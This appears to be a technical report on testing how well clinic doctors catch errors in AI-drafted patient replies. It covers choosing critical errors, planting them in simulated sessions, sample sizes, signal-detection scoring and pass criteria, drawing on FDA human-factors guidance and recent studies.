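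Harms to rights fit neither method well. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the 2022 FDA draft defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Someone who applied that definition to a hiring system could score an unlawful rejection as harmless. In the clinic, an AI-written draft might include another patient's HIV result. The disclosure would cause no physical injury, but few patients would accept that more accurate appointment times could offset it.

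Evaluators should treat a serious breach of rights as critical in itself, alongside death and serious injury. They should also look at who is affected by the errors, since a total can hide discrimination. If most wrong appointment details go to patients who write in a second language, 2,250 errors a year are a worse problem than the same number spread evenly, even though the expected harm would be identical.

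### When the rules disagree

None of these methods is good enough to use alone. Severity is the safest basis for deciding what must stay on the list, because it does not depend on rates that nobody knows. Expected harm is better for putting the list in order and for finding common errors that a severity rule would leave out. The clinic could combine them as follows:

1. **Mark the critical pairs.** A task and an AI error form a critical pair if a reviewer's failure could realistically lead to death, serious injury or a serious breach of rights. The team should write down the chain of events so that other people can challenge it. It should not remove a pair just because someone thinks the error is rare.
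2. **Exempt a pair only on evidence.** If software blocks every draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner, and the clinic has tested the block, the doctor's own check for that error can move down the list. An assurance from the company that sells the software would not be enough.
3. **Estimate expected harm as a range.** The team should use a low and a high figure for every uncertain input, including severity. Patients should help to set the severity scores, and everyone should agree on them before seeing the ranking they produce.
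4. **Order the critical pairs by expected harm.** If the ranges overlap, priority should go to errors that nobody is likely to catch later, and then to checks on which a lot of present safety depends.
5. **Add any other error that could plausibly come first.** The team should then ask whether a test of reviewers is the best response to it.

In the example, the missed emergency and the wrong dose are both critical, so they stay on the list whatever their rates. On the estimates given, the missed emergency ranks first. If the AI's true rate of missing emergencies were one in 5,000, the expected harm would be 400 and the wrong dose would rank above it. The order would matter little as long as the clinic had time to test both.

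The ibuprofen error is also critical, though it has no estimate yet. The clinic should still rank it, because doctors are unlikely to notice a missing warning and the patient may buy the tablets without speaking to anyone who knows what else she takes.

The appointment error joins the list at step 5, because it comes first on one reasonable set of scores and last on another. The team does not have to decide which set is right. About 100 of every 2,000 drafts contain this error, so the clinic can learn how often doctors miss it by checking a sample of ordinary replies, without a simulation. The clinic may not need doctors to catch the error at all. Software that copied the date and time directly from the booking system would prevent most of these errors, and the FDA, following ISO 14971, prefers a safer design to added protections, and either to warnings and training. The doctors could then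 spend their hours in the test on emergencies, doses and missing warnings.

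## Turning the chosen tasks into test scenarios with planted errors

The clinic's short list has three errors that its doctors must catch: a missed emergency, a wrong dose and a missing warning about ibuprofen. To test the doctors, the clinic needs drafts that contain these errors and a larger number of sound drafts to mix them with. It also needs a setting in which the doctors work much as they would on a normal day.

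### Conditions for a valid test

The FDA's conditions for the final simulated-use test of a medical device date from 2016, and Emergo by UL reports that the August 2026 revision did not fundamentally change them. Most of the conditions stop a company from getting better results in the test than real users would get at work.

| Condition | Reason | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants represent the real users | People with different knowledge and habits make different errors | The clinic's own doctors, including locums, but nobody from the software company |
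| They use the final design | A late change can remove one error and introduce another | The current screen and the current AI model |
| They perform every critical task | Doing one task safely is no evidence about the others | Each critical error appears at least once, over several sessions if necessary |
| The surroundings are realistic | Distractions and other work affect how people use a device | A full inbox, a telephone that rings and the usual amount of time |
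| Training matches what real users get, and has time to fade | Extra or very recent training makes people look more capable than they will be | The clinic's usual introduction to the software, at least a day earlier |
| Participants do not think aloud | People who narrate their work do not behave as they normally would | The doctor works in silence and answers questions afterwards |

Thinking aloud is acceptable in a formative test, where the aim is to find out what confuses people. In the final test it could hide the failure the clinic is looking for, because a doctor who has to describe each step will probably notice that he skipped the record and go back to open it.

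Testers can also help people without meaning to. If real users would have the instructions available, the FDA wants them available in the test too, but testers should not tell anyone to read them. Anyone answering a telephone helpline should be outside the room and should not guide the caller through the task. The clinic should likewise leave its drug reference and the pharmacist's number where doctors usually find them, without mentioning either. It would also help if the person running the session did not know which draft was wrong.

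Noh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, ran a test of this kind on a device that monitors patients' circulation during surgery. They based the hazards in their scenarios on problems reported to the FDA about similar devices. Fifteen anaesthetists from eight institutions worked through 49 tasks across nine scenarios in a mock operating theatre while observers watched through a one-way mirror. The anaesthetists completed 98.2% of the tasks. A few held the probe the wrong way round, probably out of habit from other devices. Students without that habit might not have made the error, which is a good reason to test with representative users.

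The training in this test is less convincing. The anaesthetists had about 15 minutes of instruction and five minutes to try the device, then waited ten minutes before starting the test. The FDA suggests a break of an hour in some cases and a day or more in others. A ten-minute break is unlikely to show what people will have forgotten a week later.

### When to ask instead of watch

Some critical tasks leave nothing to observe. The FDA gives the example of a device that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich room. Testers would probably learn little by telling a nurse that the room was oxygen-rich and watching what she did, so they should ask her where the device is safe to use.

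The clinic has several tasks like this. It cannot see what a doctor believes the AI has read, or whether he knows that a hospital letter may arrive a week late. It could stage task 12 (having the drafting switched off) by giving him a run of bad drafts, but this would take up most of a session and make him suspicious of every draft that followed. It would be much quicker to ask him what would make him want the drafting stopped and whom he would call.

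These questions should wait until he has finished the last draft, since even a neutral question about medicines might prompt him to open the next patient's record. Where the clinic can observe a task, questions are a poor substitute for observation. The FDA warns that people may make several errors without noticing any, and have no complaints afterwards.

### What the FDA's draft guidance on AI adds

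The 2016 conditions were not written with AI in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that want to sell such devices, FDA asks for evidence that users can correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the information they get. A usability evaluation should show that users can both find the information and apply it. In the ibuprofen case, finding it means opening the medicine list, and applying it means changing the advice. If the clinic tested only whether doctors could find the list, a doctor who looked at "apixaban" and still approved the reply would pass.

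The FDA expects users to have more trouble interpreting a model when they have little training in reading its output, when they must act urgently, when no biological mechanism obviously explains the result, and when updates change the model. At least two of these apply here, since a missed emergency is urgent and the clinic's supplier presumably updates its model. The agency also wants companies to explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they release. Such differences matter for planted errors too, because a doctor who can catch last year's errors may not catch a new model's.

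The draft also covers harms that aren't serious, so a company might have to consider wrong appointment details as well as overdoses. For some devices, the FDA suggests asking whether the user does at least as well with the device as without it. Biro's simulation could not show this.

The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising it and drafting separate advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale. The separate advice may better suit software that writes replies, provided the FDA regards the clinic's tool as a medical device.

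### Sampling from too many scenarios

Nuclear engineers also have far more possible scenarios than they can test. NUREG-0711, the guide that NRC staff use to review applicants' human factors programmes, describes sampling across plant conditions, personnel tasks and situational factors. One scenario might combine a leak, the switch to pumping water from the sump, and several alarms sounding at once.

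For AI review, the plant condition becomes the kind of AI error, the personnel task becomes the reviewer's task, and the situational factor becomes workload or interruption. Five kinds of error, six tasks and four situations would give the clinic 120 combinations. Many make no sense. For example, a doctor does not need the patient's record to spot a misspelt greeting. The clinic can drop those combinations first, then match each remaining error to the task in which the reviewer is most likely to catch it.

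The clinic should then rotate the situations so that each error isn't always tested in the same one. If the missed emergency always came after an interruption and the wrong dose always came on a quiet morning, the clinic could not tell whether doctors missed the emergency because it was hard to recognise or because they had been interrupted. In the plan below, each doctor does three sessions on different days, with one planted error in each.

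| Planted error | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency (task 1) | Interruption | Overfull inbox | Quiet morning |
| Wrong dose (task 3) | Overfull inbox | Quiet morning | Interruption |
| Missing ibuprofen warning (task 4) | Quiet morning | Interruption | Overfull inbox |

Every doctor encounters each error and each situation once, and the three groups together cover all nine combinations. The order of the sessions should also vary, because doctors may become more careful after the first.

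The clinic still has to decide how hard to make the situations. If it picks only the worst ones, it will find weaknesses quickly but learn little about an average day. A random sample of ordinary days would show what an average day is like but would almost never include an emergency. The FDA recommends including rare scenarios in proportion to the harm an error could do, which seems right for deciding which errors to plant. For workload, the clinic can make the overfull inbox as long as the longest one it recorded when it watched its doctors at work.

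No regulator has said how many test scenarios are enough for AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the main standards and guidance that apply to such systems in drug development and found no minimum requirements for testing their behaviour with scenarios. They treat human review as a safeguard that needs validating along with the rest of the workflow, so a company could not call its system low-risk just because a person approves the output.

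### Choosing the errors

The clinic's own past errors are the natural place to start, since nobody can call them unrealistic. But the clinic knows only about the errors that somebody noticed, so a test built from these would leave out the ones that everyone missed. Two experienced doctors could find some of those by comparing a few hundred sent replies with the patients' records, though a sample that small is unlikely to include a missed emergency.

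Invented errors fill this gap, but they may not resemble the ones the AI makes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see which ones AI reviewers would catch, and acknowledges that nobody knows how this mix compares with the errors in real papers. The clinic would have the same problem. If reviewers missed 40% of the errors that one of its doctors invented, their miss rate on the AI's own errors could be higher or lower.

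It may be better to have the AI produce the error itself. The clinic could delete apixaban from a copy of the patient's record, have the system draft a reply from that copy, and then show the doctor the draft with the complete record. The reply would contain the error but still be written in the system's usual fluent style. The scenario is also realistic, because the system would make the same error if it drafted a reply before the hospital's letter arrived.

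Errors also differ in how easy they are to see. An obvious one, such as another patient's name in the greeting, shows whether the doctor read the draft at all. It is useful while the clinic is trying out the test, but in the real sessions it could make him more suspicious than usual. Plausible errors better test how well he checks, and the hardest to catch may be drafts that state the facts correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Burugupalli and colleagues describe a system that correctly reports that a clinical trial is recruiting too slowly but blames the hospitals, when the trial's entry criteria are the cause. In the clinic, a draft might correctly note that a patient's dizziness began last week but blame hot weather, although she started a new blood pressure tablet the day it began.

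The clinic should plant omissions as well as wrong statements, because omissions require a different kind of check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that in legal drafting, a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but has to redo the research to find an important case that the AI left out. Doctors looking for a missing warning therefore need the whole record and enough time to use it. If the clinic gave them only the draft and the patient's message, they would have no fair chance of catching the ibuprofen error.

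It is less clear that doctors are worse at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. The simulation had only four planted errors, so it could easily have missed a difference. There is stronger evidence that AI systems are worse at catching omissions. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. So the clinic should not rely on an AI system to judge whether a doctor could have noticed what a draft left out.

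Two or three other doctors, who will not take the test, should make that judgement. They should read each wrong draft with the full record, no time limit and a warning that something may be wrong, though not what. If one of them finds the error and the others agree once they see it, a reviewer could have caught it. If nobody finds it because the information was not in the record, the clinic needs some other safeguard, since no reviewer could catch it. If they cannot agree that the draft is wrong, the clinic should drop it from the test, because a doctor who does not flag it may simply hold a different opinion.

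The clinic should not drop an error just because one of the experts missed it. The FDA describes two hypothetical apps that use the same model to diagnose skin disease from photographs. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photographs as low quality, but some of those were good pictures of difficult cases. Removing every difficult error from the test would similarly make the clinic's doctors look better.

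The experts should also read the supposedly sound drafts. If one contains an unnoticed error, a doctor who corrects it will appear to have raised a false alarm. AI reviewers could help, since Litvak found that different models catch partly different errors. However, the test did not measure how often they objected to correct content.

### How often errors should appear

The share of drafts that are wrong affects the share of errors that people miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in visual search, where people looking for a target among other objects miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect is awkward for testers because the errors that matter most to the clinic are very rare.

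*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label cases for AI systems. As targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the cases contained one. When 90% of the cases contained a target, they raised false alarms on more than half of the rest. Since misses fell as false alarms rose, the labellers had probably become more willing to say "yes" rather than better at telling the cases apart.

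Combining several people's judgements reduced both kinds of error in all but the two conditions where individuals were wrong more than half the time. If most people miss a rare target, a majority vote will usually miss it too, so a clinic should not assume a second signature would solve the problem.

The effect may be larger or smaller when people read draft replies than when they label. If it carries over, earlier experiments have probably understated how much reviewers miss at work, because between about a fifth and a half of the AI outputs in Biro's, Dratsch's and Taib's studies were wrong, whereas the clinic's AI misses an emergency in only one draft out of 2,000. But doctors may try harder when a real patient will receive the reply, in which case the experiments would overstate how much doctors miss.

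The clinic could avoid the problem by planting errors at their real frequency, but the test would take far too long. The next table shows how long one doctor would take to reach ten planted errors at 90 seconds per draft.

| Share of drafts with a planted error | Drafts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 41 | 410 | About 10 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 2,000 | 50 hours |
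| 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 500 hours |

A test in which half the drafts contain planted errors needs few drafts, but a doctor who has found three errors in the first six is hunting for errors rather than doing his usual job, and he may do it very well. If only one draft in 2,000 contained an error, he would behave normally, but the clinic would wait months for a result.

One error among forty ordinary drafts is a reasonable compromise. The session takes about an hour, and a doctor can get through most of it without seeing anything alarming. But each session produces only one result for the planted error, so the clinic has to spread the test over many doctors. Emergencies would also be almost fifty times as common as in real life. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic, but an error might reach a real patient.

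The clinic can at least test whether the frequency of emergencies affects how many its own doctors miss. It could give some of them short batches, each with one emergency of the same kind among four ordinary drafts. If they miss 20% in the short batches and other doctors miss 40% in the long session, the share missed at work may well be above 40%. The clinic could not calculate how far above, because nobody knows whether the trend continues in a straight line down to one in 2,000.

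A report of the miss rate from this kind of test should also give the share of drafts that were wrong. A software company may report that reviewers missed 10% of errors when half the drafts were wrong. The clinic might find that its reviewers missed 40% when one draft in 41 was wrong, and both figures could be correct.

### A complete scenario for the clinic

A 58-year-old man asks for more of the antacid tablets that helped him last month. Near the end of a long message, he mentions that since breakfast he has had the burning even when sitting still, and that his jaw aches and he feels clammy. He may be having a heart attack. The AI's draft reply agrees to the tablets and suggests smaller meals. To create this error, the clinic removed those symptoms from the message before giving it to the AI, then restored them for the doctor.

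Three doctors who are not taking the test have read the message and the draft, and all would tell him to call an ambulance at once. Everything a reviewer needs is in the message, so this scenario mainly tests task 1. It also lets the clinic see whether the doctor, after recognising the danger, chooses the wrong response (task 5) or presses the wrong button (task 6).

The other forty messages come from the clinic's archive, with names and details changed. Two of the drafts contain a wrong appointment detail, because the AI makes that error in about one draft in 20. Another gives correct but surprising advice, telling a patient to keep taking his aspirin before a dentist removes a tooth. A doctor who deletes this advice also makes an error. The rest are sound, and a few are routine enough to approve in seconds.

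The session runs as follows:

1. The doctor sits at his usual desk with a training copy of the software, a working telephone and the clinic's normal reference material. He had the usual introduction to the software at least a day earlier.
2. The facilitator explains that this is a trial of the drafting system with a typical inbox and that drafts may contain errors, as they do at work. The facilitator does not know where the planted error is.
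3. The doctor has 60 minutes for 41 drafts, or about 88 seconds each. The clinic chose this limit because its doctors clear about forty drafts an hour on a normal day.
4. The man's message comes somewhere between the 15th and the 35th. Its position varies, so that doctors who have finished cannot tell their colleagues where to look.
5. Ten seconds after the doctor opens the message, the phone rings and a receptionist asks him a routine question that takes two minutes. For half of the doctors in the interruption group, the call comes during an ordinary message instead.
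6. If the doctor rings the patient, an actor answers.

The clinic varies the time of the call to see whether a doctor who loses his place during this particular check is more likely to miss the emergency (task 9). The session contains only one emergency because a doctor who has just found one will look for another. The FDA similarly says that people should use a public defibrillator only once in a test, because nobody gets a practice attempt in a real emergency.

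The time limit is meant to reproduce the doctor's workload. The FDA advises against timing a task unless speed matters clinically, so the clinic should not give him credit for finishing early. But the clinic should record how long he takes to contact the man after opening the message, because minutes matter in a heart attack.

Before the first session, the clinic writes down what will count as success:

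| What the doctor does | Result |
|---|---|
| Rings the man, or sends a reply, and tells him to call an ambulance now | Success |
| Passes the message to a colleague and confirms that the colleague is calling the man immediately | Success |
| Sends the draft, realises the error and reaches the man before the session ends | Close call |
| Sends the draft without urgent advice, whether or not he edits it | Failure |
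| Offers an appointment tomorrow | Failure |
| Marks the message as urgent but leaves it in the queue | Failure |
| Runs out of time before he opens the message | Not reached, recorded separately |

Without a written rule, testers would be tempted to score a colleague generously. If a doctor adds "come in if it gets worse", someone would argue for half a mark because the doctor has clearly noticed something, but the man would still be at home. The clinic also records close calls separately from successes. Noh and colleagues counted a task as completed if the participant recovered from a close call, which is reasonable when someone holds a probe the wrong way round and then turns it. Correcting a reassuring reply after the patient has read it may be too late, because he may have switched off his phone and gone to lie down.

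After the hour, the facilitator first asks every doctor how the session went and whether anything was difficult, and then asks about particular messages. Doctors who caught the emergency get the same questions as those who missed it, because some may have caught it by luck. For example, one doctor might have opened the message only because he recognised the man's name.

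## How many reviewers to test, how to score them and what counts as a pass

If one doctor sends the antacid reply in a test, the clinic knows that its reviewers can miss an emergency. It needs to test many more doctors to estimate how often this happens. Medical device companies usually start with 15 participants, a number that comes from research on a different question.

### Where the figure of 15 comes from

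The FDA recommends at least 15 participants in a final test, and at least 15 from each group whose characteristics or tasks would affect how they use the device. If both doctors and nurses approved the clinic's drafts, the clinic would probably need 30 people. None of the changes Research Collective lists in the August 2026 revision affects this minimum. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* (Choi, Kim and Jang, 2025) cites the same number from IEC TR 62366-2, a technical report that accompanies the international usability standard.

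The FDA takes its figure from Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). Sixty people with varying computer experience tried the same software, and Faulkner counted all the problems they found between them. Faulkner then drew random groups of different sizes from the 60 and calculated what share of those problems each group would have found.

| People in the group | Share of known problems found, on average | Share found by the worst group |
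|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Each participant beyond 15 adds very little, so the FDA calls 15 a practical minimum. Some companies use fewer. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* tested the pump with 12 nurses, and cites earlier research in which five to eight people found 80% to 90% of problems. That agrees with Faulkner's average for five people, but one of Faulkner's groups of five found only 55%, and a company's group could do as badly.

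Faulkner's percentages show what share of the known problems a test group found, not how often people miss something. A problem counts as found once one person runs into it, so a medicine tab that one doctor in 15 overlooks counts the same as a tab that 14 overlook. The list of known problems includes only those that at least one of the 60 people had, so it probably leaves out anything that happens once in 500 attempts. The FDA describes the final test as mainly qualitative, meant to find the part of the interface that causes an error rather than to measure how often the error happens.

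### What 15 reviewers can show

If each doctor has the same probability p of missing a certain planted error, the chance that at least one of 15 doctors misses it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. Choi and colleagues cite the standard's example of a problem that affects a quarter of users, which 15 people would reveal 99% of the time. The chance is lower for rarer misses, at 79% if p is 0.10, 54% if it is 0.05 and only 14% if it is 0.01.

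A small test is therefore likely to expose a bad check. If the clinic's doctors miss 40% of emergencies, the chance that all 15 would catch the planted one is about one in 2,000. If six of the 15 miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is very wide, from 16% to 68%, but even a 16% miss rate would be alarming.

The same test is poor at showing that a check is good. If all 15 doctors catch the emergency, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 18%, because 15 doctors with that miss rate would still all catch it one time in 20. In the earlier example, the AI drafted routine advice for 50 emergencies a year, and someone intervened in time in half of the cases that doctors let through. At a miss rate of 18%, four or five patients a year would still come to harm.

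The next table shows how many independent trials the clinic would need to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence. A trial is one doctor reviewing one planted error.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed if nobody misses | Trials needed if one trial is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Few clinics have 59 doctors, but several that use the same drafting system could pool their results if their screens and workloads are similar. A clinic with 12 doctors can test all of them, so it doesn't have to estimate how untested doctors would do, but it would still be uncertain how these 12 would handle a different emergency.

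### Why extra errors per person count for less

It is tempting to get to 59 by giving each of the 15 doctors four emergencies over four sessions, which makes 60 trials. But the trials are not independent. A doctor who skims long messages will tend to miss several of the emergencies, and a doctor who reads to the end will tend to catch them all. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

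**Effective trials = people × errors each ÷ (1 + (errors each − 1) × correlation)**

The correlation measures how alike one person's results are. At 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 60 trials give about as much information as 32 independent ones. If nobody missed any of them, the upper bound would be roughly 9%, compared with 5% for 60 independent trials. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the clinic should replace it with an estimate from its own results. The equivalent number of independent trials would be 60 if the correlation were zero and 15 if it were 1.

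The clinic should spend its money on more doctors first, because more sessions with the same 15 won't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size for 15 doctors can't exceed 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50, however many errors each one reviews. About 28 doctors reviewing four errors each would reach 59.

It should also vary the emergencies. If every doctor gets the antacid message, the result shows how well doctors spot that heart attack, and a stroke or a blood clot might be much easier or harder to recognise.

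### Separating skill from caution

A doctor who rejects nearly everything will miss few errors, so a miss rate alone can make that doctor look better than they are. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose scoring reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say "yes". Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

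The theory assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the doctor. Wrong drafts arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and he acts when his suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of his threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

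**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))**

The hit rate is the share of wrong drafts that the doctor catches, or one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A positive c means the doctor needs a lot of evidence before objecting.

| | Wrong drafts caught | Sound drafts rejected | d′ | c |
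|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Doctor B | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | +0.4 |

Doctor A catches more errors, but would also reject about 15 of the 38 sound drafts in the clinic's test session, compared with two for Doctor B. Doctor B is much better at telling wrong drafts from sound ones. If B became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the errors, he or she would reject only about 11% of the sound drafts. B may only need a reason to object more often, while A needs better information, perhaps the medicine list beside the draft.

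But a high d′ should not be enough to pass. A patient with chest pain is safer with A until B's threshold changes, so the clinic should judge critical errors by the miss rate and use d′ to decide how to reduce misses.

Signal detection can also help check whether training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that taught intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images. The training set contained 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so the analysts could have improved simply by learning to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion moved 0.12 towards answering "AI", which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real skill, although a small shift towards answering "AI" can't be ruled out. A clinic that sends its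 doctors on a course about automation bias should make the same check, because doctors who catch more errors afterwards may just be rejecting more drafts.

The clinic's session has only one planted emergency, so a doctor who catches it has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which scored how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. With this correction, a doctor who wrongly rejects two of 38 sound drafts has a d′ of 2.2 if he catches the emergency and 0.8 if he misses it. A score that depends so heavily on one draft is useless for judging an individual, so the clinic should calculate d′ for its doctors as a group. The group figure will somewhat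 understate their skill if some are much more cautious than others.

The clinic also has to define a false alarm. Doctors often rewrite drafts for tone, and counting those edits would make them seem to raise too many false alarms. Only a change that removes or contradicts correct medical content should count, such as deleting the advice to keep taking aspirin. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that for unfair outputs, testers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can score anyone. An official who overrides a hiring score may have caught an error by one standard and raised a false alarm by another.

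### Passing by explaining every error

Under the FDA's rule for passing, which sets no numerical threshold, the test should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and could be eliminated or reduced by a better interface. The company therefore investigates every error and asks each participant how it happened.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three of 15 participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The company learns from interviews that the options on the screen confused all three, as well as two participants who made no error. It redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error. Knowing why people failed is much more useful to the company than knowing how many did.

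Some errors can remain. In another example, several people using a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, despite reading the warning, because "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this risk, since another redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection. A doctor might give the same reason for not opening records. The clinic should be slower to accept it, because the possible harm is greater and the clinic could put the medicines on the screen where he can't avoid seeing them.

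If a company finds a serious flaw, the FDA does not accept a promise to fix it in the next version. Nor does it accept extra training as a solution unless the company has data showing that the training works.

This rule works better for pumps than for reviewers. A well-designed connector can make it impossible to attach the wrong tube, but no screen will make doctors recognise every heart attack. Some misses will remain after the clinic has fixed everything it can, and whether they are tolerable depends on how many there are. The clinic should follow the FDA in investigating every miss, but it also needs to know the miss rate.

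### A threshold, and the cardiac-arrest monitor

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Kim and Jang, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a numerical pass mark. The system collects patients' vital signs and displays a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest. Twenty-two intensive care nurses in South Korea worked through 18 tasks in 20 minutes in a mock nurses' station. The researchers had set a goal of at least 70% task success, and the overall result was 90%, so the system passed.

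| Task | Critical? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check an alarm's severity and the patient's breathing rate | Yes | 73% |
| Check an alarm's severity and the patient's heart rate | Yes | 91% |
| Silence an alarm temporarily | Yes | 100% |
| Set the thresholds for the cardiac arrest alarms | No | 45% |
| Review the trend in a patient's risk score | No | 55% |
| Discharge a patient from the system | No | 100% |

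The average of 90% gives easy tasks, such as discharging a patient, the same weight as reading an alarm correctly. On the worst critical task, six of the 22 nurses failed. This 27% failure rate just met the goal of below 30%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 50%, so the true rate could easily have been above the limit.

The choice of critical tasks is also debatable. Twelve nurses could not set the alarm thresholds, mainly because the button was hard to see, and a threshold set too high could delay the warning of a cardiac arrest. If the researchers had classed this task as critical, the system would have failed by their own standard.

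Oh and colleagues say the nurses misread alarms because the colours differed from those on their previous system, and expect these errors to become rarer with training and use. They may be right, but the FDA would want data to support this.

The more basic limitation is that none of the 18 tasks required the nurses to notice that a risk score was wrong. All 22 nurses found the score when the researchers asked them to check it, but this tested only whether they could operate the system. A hospital that wanted evidence of human oversight would have to include some wrong scores in its test.

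A threshold can still be useful if it is justified and set separately for each critical error. Suppose the clinic will tolerate at most one patient a year being harmed because a doctor approved a draft that missed an emergency. If there are 50 such drafts a year and a 50% chance that someone catches the error later, the doctors can miss no more than 4%. To show this with 95% confidence, the clinic would need 74 independent trials without a single miss. The doctors in Biro's simulation missed far more than 4% of the errors, so testing alone will probably not get the clinic near this figure. It might do better to have software send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, so that less depends on the doctor.

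### Comparing reviewers with and without the AI

Radiology researchers often use reader studies, in which doctors interpret cases both with and without an AI system. The system passes if the doctors do at least as well with it. This avoids an absolute threshold and accounts for how hard the cases are. For example, if doctors miss the same heart attack 40% of the time when they review AI drafts and 45% of the time when they write their own replies, the drafts are not the main problem.

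To avoid a misleading average, the comparison should treat right and wrong AI outputs separately, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. Where nobody recorded people's initial decisions, the study compares those who received advice with a control group who did not, and divides the change by the largest change that was possible. For example, suppose 70% of the clinic's doctors tell the man to call an ambulance when they write their own reply, and 42% do so when they start from the antacid draft. The draft has changed 28 points out of a possible 70, so doctors accepted the bad advice about 40% of the time. (The study calls this the false alarm rate, which is the opposite of how a clinic would use the term for rejected drafts.)

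To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, the clinic would need about 80 doctors working with the AI and 80 without it, with one planted error per doctor. It could use fewer if every doctor worked both with and without the AI, but then half should start with the AI and half without it. Taib's study of breast screening did not split the starting order this way.

A relative standard can also be too lenient. If doctors miss half of all emergencies with or without the drafts, the drafting system passes even though patients are no safer. A clinic that already uses the system still needs to know the absolute miss rate.

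To limit costs, the clinic could start by testing 15 doctors and investigating every miss. If several doctors miss the emergency, the clinic should change the screen or the workload before paying for a larger test. Supporting a claim that the check works would take 59 or more trials, which are justified only if few or no doctors miss the emergency in the first test. Even then, the result might not hold on an ordinary working day.

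### Close calls and errors blamed on the test

A close call is an error that someone makes and then corrects before it does any harm. Oh and colleagues counted close calls as successes, whereas the infusion pump test recorded near misses separately from failures. Suppose 11 of 15 doctors catch the emergency, two send the draft and then ring the man in time, and two never notice. The success rate is 87% if close calls count as successes and 73% if they don't.

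It is best to score a reviewer on the two tasks separately. A doctor who sends the draft and then rings the man has failed at reading the message (task 1) but succeeded at correcting a reply that has gone out (task 10). His close call counts as a miss, one of four out of 15 in this example, and also as evidence that someone may catch the error later. The formula for expected harm has separate terms for the miss rate and the chance of a later catch. If the clinic counted the close call as a success in both, it would credit the same phone call twice.

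The FDA also wants testers to record repeated attempts and signs of confusion, and to ask about them afterwards. For example, a doctor who reopens the record before rejecting the draft has succeeded, but may have come close to failing.

The test itself causes some errors. The FDA calls these test artifacts, and accepts the explanation if interviews show that a condition that would not exist in real use caused the error. For example, the training copy of the software might lack the drug-interaction alert that doctors rely on. But the FDA adds that a long list of artifacts may mean that the test was too unrealistic, and that the company should repeat it.

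The excuse is easy to abuse, because nearly everyone who misses an error can say he would have been more careful with a real patient. Suppose three of 15 doctors (20%) miss the emergency. If the clinic excuses two of them and drops them from the count, the miss rate falls to one in 13 (8%). To prevent this, the clinic should count a miss as a test artifact only if someone can name a specific difference between the test and normal work that could have caused it. It should then discard that trial for every doctor who faced the same condition, including those who caught the emergency, and rerun it with the fault corrected.

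Test artifacts can also produce successes. If a doctor caught the emergency because a colleague had told him to expect one, his success doesn't show that he can do the check. The clinic should discard his trial, just as it would discard an unfair failure.

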